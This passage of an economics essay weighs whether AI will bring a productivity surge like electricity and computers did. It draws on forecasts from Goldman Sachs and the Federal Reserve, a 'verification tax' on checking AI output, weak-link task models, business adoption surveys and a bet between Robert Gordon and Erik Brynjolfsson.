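The first reason also weakens the bank's plausibility check. The 1.5 points Goldman measured in past booms is the rise in total productivity growth, so it already reflects any decline in what older technologies contributed. Its matching 1.5 points for AI is a gross figure that leaves out this decline, and the net addition in Goldman's own forecast is far smaller.

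The bank's later forecasts have changed little. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecast that productivity across the whole US economy would grow 1.7 percent a year through 2029 and 1.9 percent a year in the early 2030s. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (October 2026) reported that the bank expected AI eventually to raise productivity in developed economies by 15 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 1.4 percentage points a year, almost the same as Goldman's estimate from March 2023.

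According to Lichtenberg, Joseph Briggs, who worked on both forecasts, has since found that American firms have mostly cut routine jobs during recessions. If firms follow the same pattern with AI, some of its measured gains could come in the next downturn instead of when adoption reaches a threshold. The cost cutting that followed the fall in profits in 2001 offers some precedent.

### Windows, baselines and missing cases

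Aghion and Bunel's figure for the computer boom is about half the 1.5 points that Byrne and colleagues found, partly because Aghion and Bunel end the boom in 2007, three years after growth slowed. Extending Byrne and colleagues' boom to 2007, at their average growth rate for 2004–12, cuts the rise from 1.5 points to about 1.1. The rest of the gap comes from a different starting period and from measuring the whole economy instead of business outside farming.

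The European figure has a more serious problem. Aghion and Bunel drop 1914–20 to exclude the First World War and reconstruction, but recovery continued after 1920. Suppose European output per hour in 1921 was still 5 percent below where prewar growth would have taken it. Catching up by 1932 would add almost half a point a year to growth, more than a third of the 1.3 points, and electricity would not be the cause. The true shortfall may have been larger or smaller. Goldman's strategists also cite the return to a peacetime economy as a complication in their study of the American boom.

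Using growth after the surge as the baseline also raises the estimates, because in both episodes it was 0.4 percentage points lower than growth before the surge. Against that baseline, growth during the surge was 1.7 points higher for electricity and 1.2 points higher for computers. A slowing trend would justify raising the estimates somewhat, but the later periods are poor guides to normal growth because they include the recovery from the Depression and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

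The same choice affects forecasts that don't copy a past surge. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, expects US labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him contrasting this with the 10 percent a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. A rise of one percentage point would be about the size of the late-1990s acceleration. But Furman also calculates that productivity growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and the expected rise from that rate is only 0.4 points.

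A larger objection is that economists remember electricity and computers as precedents because surges followed them. A forecast for a new general-purpose technology should also count those that spread without a visible surge. Including three of them would lower the average gain from about 1 point to 0.4, though this is only an illustration because there is no agreed list of such technologies. Europe provides a real example, since computers spread there without a boom. Aghion and Bunel use Europe's experience with electricity but America's with computers. A European forecaster who used Europe's experience with computers would predict little or no surge from AI.

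Both subtractions also attribute the entire acceleration to the technology. Economists using growth accounting can confidently attribute only about half of the American boom to computers. Applying that fraction to Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 points leaves 0.4. For electricity, the evidence comes mainly from factories, where productivity rose far faster in the 1920s than in the American economy as a whole. Aghion and Bunel don't apply the factory figure to whole economies, but their explanation of the lag still relies on factories replacing line shafts with individual motors. Hospitals, schools and building sites may take more or less time to reorganize around AI than factories took with electricity.

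### When the clock starts

Aghion and Bunel estimate that productivity gains lagged electricity by about thirty years. They count AI's lag from the 1990s, when machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data, began to displace systems built on hand-written rules. Thirty years from then is the 2020s, so they expected productivity gains from AI within a few years of 2024.

Other starting points are at least as reasonable, such as 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of research, or 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lag is also uncertain. Goldman rounds it to 20 years, while Edquist and Henrekson put the lag for electricity at 40 to 50 years.

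| AI's starting date | 20-year lag | 30-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s, spread of machine learning | 2010s | 2020s | 2030s |
| 2012, image-recognition breakthrough | 2032 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 2022, release of ChatGPT | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |

The dates run from the 2010s, when no surge occurred, to the 2060s. The thirty-year lag doesn't quite fit Aghion and Bunel's own account either. They say the gains from electricity arrived in the 1910s, but the surge they measure begins in 1921, forty years after Edison's first central power stations. A forty-year lag from the 1990s would move AI's surge to the 2030s.

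A consistent comparison would measure both lags from a similar stage. The power stations of 1881 were an early commercial service that businesses could buy. The language models behind today's forecasts probably reached a comparable stage in the early 2020s, so a thirty-year lag would put the surge in the 2050s. Anyone who expects it much sooner has to argue that AI will spread faster than electricity did, and the comparison gives no reason to think so.

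### The 1990s at the Federal Reserve

Central bankers can't wait decades to learn when the surge begins, because a forecast of faster productivity growth affects the interest rates they set now. If firms can produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, resisted pressure to raise rates partly because he suspected that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. Later revisions to the figures confirmed this.

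Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, has made a similar case for AI. He has argued that AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which might allow the Fed to cut rates (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). FedScoop reported that he likened AI to "previous positive technology shocks" in testimony to Congress and said its effect was likely to be greater. But in an August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh 2026), he left open whether AI would cause a significant, lasting rise in productivity and, if so, when.

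The 1990s only partly support the case for lower rates. Greenspan's Fed delayed increases, but Goldman's strategists note that its main interest rate rose to a new peak in 2000 as demand boomed. They conclude that interest rates in both the 1920s and the 1990s followed the business cycle more closely than they followed productivity.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argues that a permanent rise in productivity growth could push interest rates up, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. His argument applies especially to Warsh's more ambitious claim, made in November, that growth could stay well above its long-run average if AI broadens the generation of ideas. That would be a growth effect, which neither earlier surge produced.

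Other critics focus on the present. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls the expectation of lower inflation a long-run bet, made while AI is adding to inflation. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that cutting rates in the hope of an AI miracle that had not appeared in the productivity data was too optimistic. Prices are clearly moving differently than in the computer boom, when chips were rapidly getting cheaper. By November 2026, Rugaber reports, several Fed policymakers were worried that data-center demand was raising the prices of chips, electricity and copper, and smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record.

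## Whether AI resembles electricity and computers

A forecast that copies a past surge assumes that AI will change work about as much as electricity or computers did, after a similar delay. Some critics of this assumption expect AI to fall short of the computer boom, while others expect a larger change and think the industrial revolution is a better comparison.

### Who checks the work

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argues that we would be lucky if AI matched even the computer boom, because people have to check its output. Computers mostly made it faster to calculate and to find and send information, and users could usually trust the result. If someone entered a wrong number in a spreadsheet, the total would be wrong, but the arithmetic was still correct. AI writes the legal brief or the computer program itself, and its mistakes can look as convincing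 as its correct work. Whoever is responsible for the result has to check it, which takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax". In spring 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with citations that AI had invented, which the opposing lawyers discovered.

Suppose a brief takes a lawyer ten hours to write. If AI drafts it in one hour and the lawyer checks it in five, the firm saves four hours. If the lawyer has to spend nine hours redoing the research to be sure, the firm saves no time. Frey expects AI to raise productivity where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. In customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, with much larger gains for novices. But in a trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, experienced programmers working on their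 own projects were about 19 percent slower with AI.

That trial tested tools from early 2025. When METR repeated it with later tools, programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR reported that by November 2026 public models could complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. People still need to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time, and METR's newest tasks have answers that are easy to check. Frey would expect AI to do well on such tasks.

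Studies of ordinary programming work partially support his argument. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Most of the gain is lost between writing code and delivering a useful product. Checking the code probably accounts for part of the loss, as do deciding what to build and finding people who want more software. These results suggest that the verification tax reduces the gain from AI without eliminating it.

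### Whether the surge could come sooner

In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, said that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits. He expects AI to be much faster because using it takes no special hardware or skills. Most businesses already have the computers and internet connections they need.

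Factory owners put off electrification because they would have had to replace buildings and equipment that still worked. A firm can start renting AI without first writing off an old plant. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that most firms using AI rent it from outside suppliers and invest little in capital of their own.

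Adoption so far supports a weaker claim than Brynjolfsson's. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* cites a 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. The paper estimated that generative AI spread through workplaces after ChatGPT's release as fast as computers had after the release of the IBM PC. The PC came out in 1981, and the productivity boom began about 14 years later. The same interval from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put AI's surge around 2036.

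Firms that rent AI still have to reorganize to use it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) distinguishes the cost of running AI from the one-time cost of fitting it into a firm's systems. The price of computing power has fallen steeply, although memory chips have become scarce. The cost of fitting AI into a firm is often high, and nobody observes it directly. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs told Marketplace that firms have to restructure their workflows and get workers comfortable with the technology. The law firm Wilson Sonsini built an AI tool to review contracts for cloud services, but a lawyer still finalizes each one. The firm's chief innovation officer compared the tool to a new hire, who slows everyone down at first.

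AI may eventually shorten the time firms need to reorganize around it, for instance by writing the software that connects it to their records, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign a factory. A somewhat shorter lag than the one for computers is therefore plausible, but a boom within a year or two of adoption would have no precedent in either electrification or the computer boom.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

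The argument that AI could do more for productivity than electricity or computers did starts from its use in research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily and colleagues compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the compound microscope. The light bulb gave productivity only a one-time boost, while the dynamo was a general-purpose technology. The microscope made research itself more productive, and they call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention". It can raise productivity growth for longer than a technology that only improves production, because it lowers the cost of new discoveries.

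Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence for the microscope comparison includes patents, company earnings calls, the topics people ask AI about, and case studies from finance, health care, information services and electricity generation. These indicators are better evidence that researchers use AI than of how many extra discoveries result. Their forecast is also more cautious than the comparison might suggest. According to Fortune (2025), they think the most likely outcome is a "noteworthy contribution" to the level of labor productivity, but they see a wide range of possible outcomes. They point out that productivity grew slowly even as smartphones, cloud computing and earlier kinds of AI matured, so generative AI could be another innovation that only keeps growth at its usual rate.

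Other researchers think AI could change the growth process itself. Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), considers growth of more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the industrial revolution did.

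Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but they don't think the arguments justify high confidence. Their reasoning is that a growing economy can buy more machines but not more people, and each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. If AI could do everything workers do, an economy could reinvest its income in both machines and the equivalent of workers. Doubling both would roughly double output, even with no new ideas. The larger AI workforce would also include more researchers, whose discoveries would raise output further and fund still more AI. Electricity and computers never produced this cycle because both still needed people to work alongside them.

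### Weak links

The main objection is that AI may do most tasks long before it can do all of them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a set of interdependent tasks. They call the slowly improving tasks "weak links" because these limit output no matter how fast the others improve.

An office whose work consists of drafting and checking shows how this works. A is the amount of drafting, B is the amount of checking, and Y is the finished work. With equal weight on the two tasks, a simple version of Jones and Tonetti's formula is

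$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. The tasks are poor substitutes when σ is below 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B). In the table, checking stays at 1 while AI increases drafting.

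| Drafting | Finished work, poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | Finished work, good substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | Unlimited |

When drafting and checking are poor substitutes for each other, a thousandfold increase in drafting only doubles the finished work. If the office doubles its checking by moving drafters to it, finished work can rise to at most four times its original level. To go beyond that, AI has to speed up the checking too. Frey's verification tax is a weak link of this kind.

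Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth came from shifting more and more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have had almost no TFP growth from then to 2023. When they project the model forward and let automation also speed up research, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than with constant growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Even the version of the model that ends in explosive growth looks much like the others for the first 75 years.

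These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks each industry had automated by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that better estimates could change the results. They also set the model's parameters from past automation, so the slow acceleration partly reflects that history. If AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, weak links will still matter, but there may be fewer of them by 2040 than in the model.

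That possibility is easiest to examine in research, where the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Their examples include protein research, AI coding tools that accelerate work on AI itself, and OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, but Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative.

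In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The next month, its chief said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Even if the pace of AI research doubled, that would show only that weak links hadn't stopped progress in one unusually digital field. Drug trials, construction and patient care have weak links that faster programming doesn't remove.

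### The US figures by late 2026

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are erratic, and those for the first two quarters were 0.8 and 1.4 percent. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the full year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average growth since the end of 2019 at the same 2.1 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Productivity growth has clearly picked up, but only to its average since 1947, which is below the roughly 3 percent of the computer boom.

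Frey is more pessimistic about the same economy. He cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which grew only 0.2 percent over 2025. He contrasts this with official growth of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter, but that is an annualized rate for a single quarter, so the figures cover different periods. The gap still suggests that some of the pickup came from a busy economy.

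The timing is another reason for caution about AI's role. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, whose effect on productivity has so far been small. In Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, another of the economists behind the J-curve, says the statistics probably now reflect an older kind of AI, the machine learning of the 2010s, with generative AI still too new to show up. That would fit the timing, but so would causes unrelated to AI. Rock, McAfee and Brynjolfsson founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

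How many firms use AI depends on which firms a survey covers and what it counts as use.

| Respondents | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes | End of 2025 | 18% |
| US firms with more than 250 employees | 2025–26 | About 30% |
| Executives in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| Mostly large firms (AI in at least one function) | 2025 | 88% |

The 18 percent figure comes from Census Bureau data in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). More than 20 percent of businesses expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, according to Conor Gowder's summary for the nonprofit SSTI. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports the four-country survey, which reached nearly 6,000 executives. World Commerce Review gives the figures for larger firms, the last of them from the consultancy McKinsey. By the higher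 counts, AI use has already passed Goldman's threshold of half of all businesses, but by the Census count it is still far below that.

The surveys agree better on how deeply firms use AI. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed believe AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller. They also report that the gains come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve attribute a similar gap between perceived and measured gains to a delay between using AI and selling more as a result. The gap could equally come from executives overestimating a tool they chose to buy.

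### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Robert Gordon, a skeptic of the computer boom, has bet Brynjolfsson $400 that US productivity in private business outside farming will grow by no more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. McAfee notes that growth averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Gordon thinks AI will raise productivity but doubts that it can automate enough work to transform the economy as electricity did.

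Brynjolfsson is ahead. The official average of 2.1 percent starts one quarter before the bet does, but if growth has averaged about that much so far, he would win with about 1.2 percent a year from late 2026 to the end of 2029. That is less than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle. The 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66 percent chance.

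The terms of the bet don't mention AI, however. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed almost nothing to the productivity pickup that put him ahead. Gordon could also lose and still be right that AI matters less than electricity did.

### Telling a late surge from no surge

AI's small effects so far could precede a productivity surge or no surge at all, and today's national statistics would look the same in both cases. Suppose that firms using AI produce 30 percent of output, and that over three years AI has raised output per hour in those firms by 2 percent. National output per hour is then 0.6 percent higher, which adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. That is less than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revision to productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026, from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. If 2 percent is all that AI can add, its spread to every firm will raise national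 output per hour by 2 percent in total, and no surge will follow. But if those firms have only attached AI to their old ways of working, as the Taftville mill attached a motor to its old shafts, the larger gains are still to come.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included expected gains from AI in its productivity projections for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. If those gains don't appear, tax revenue will fall short of what the government expected.

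Comparisons between industries could reveal AI's effect on productivity before the national average does. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance and professional services are among the most exposed, and construction and transportation are among the least. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed group, but it also did before generative AI, and the trends have changed little since. A widening gap in growth would be evidence that AI was raising productivity, though researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a slump in construction.

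Comparing firms that redesigned their work around AI with similar firms that only bought subscriptions would provide even better evidence. Well-managed firms will probably reorganize first and would have improved anyway, so researchers would need to know how each group was performing beforehand. If the reorganized firms pulled ahead while most others had yet to reorganize, a delayed surge would become much more likely. If the reorganized firms had no measurable advantage after several years, delay would no longer be a good explanation for weak national productivity figures.
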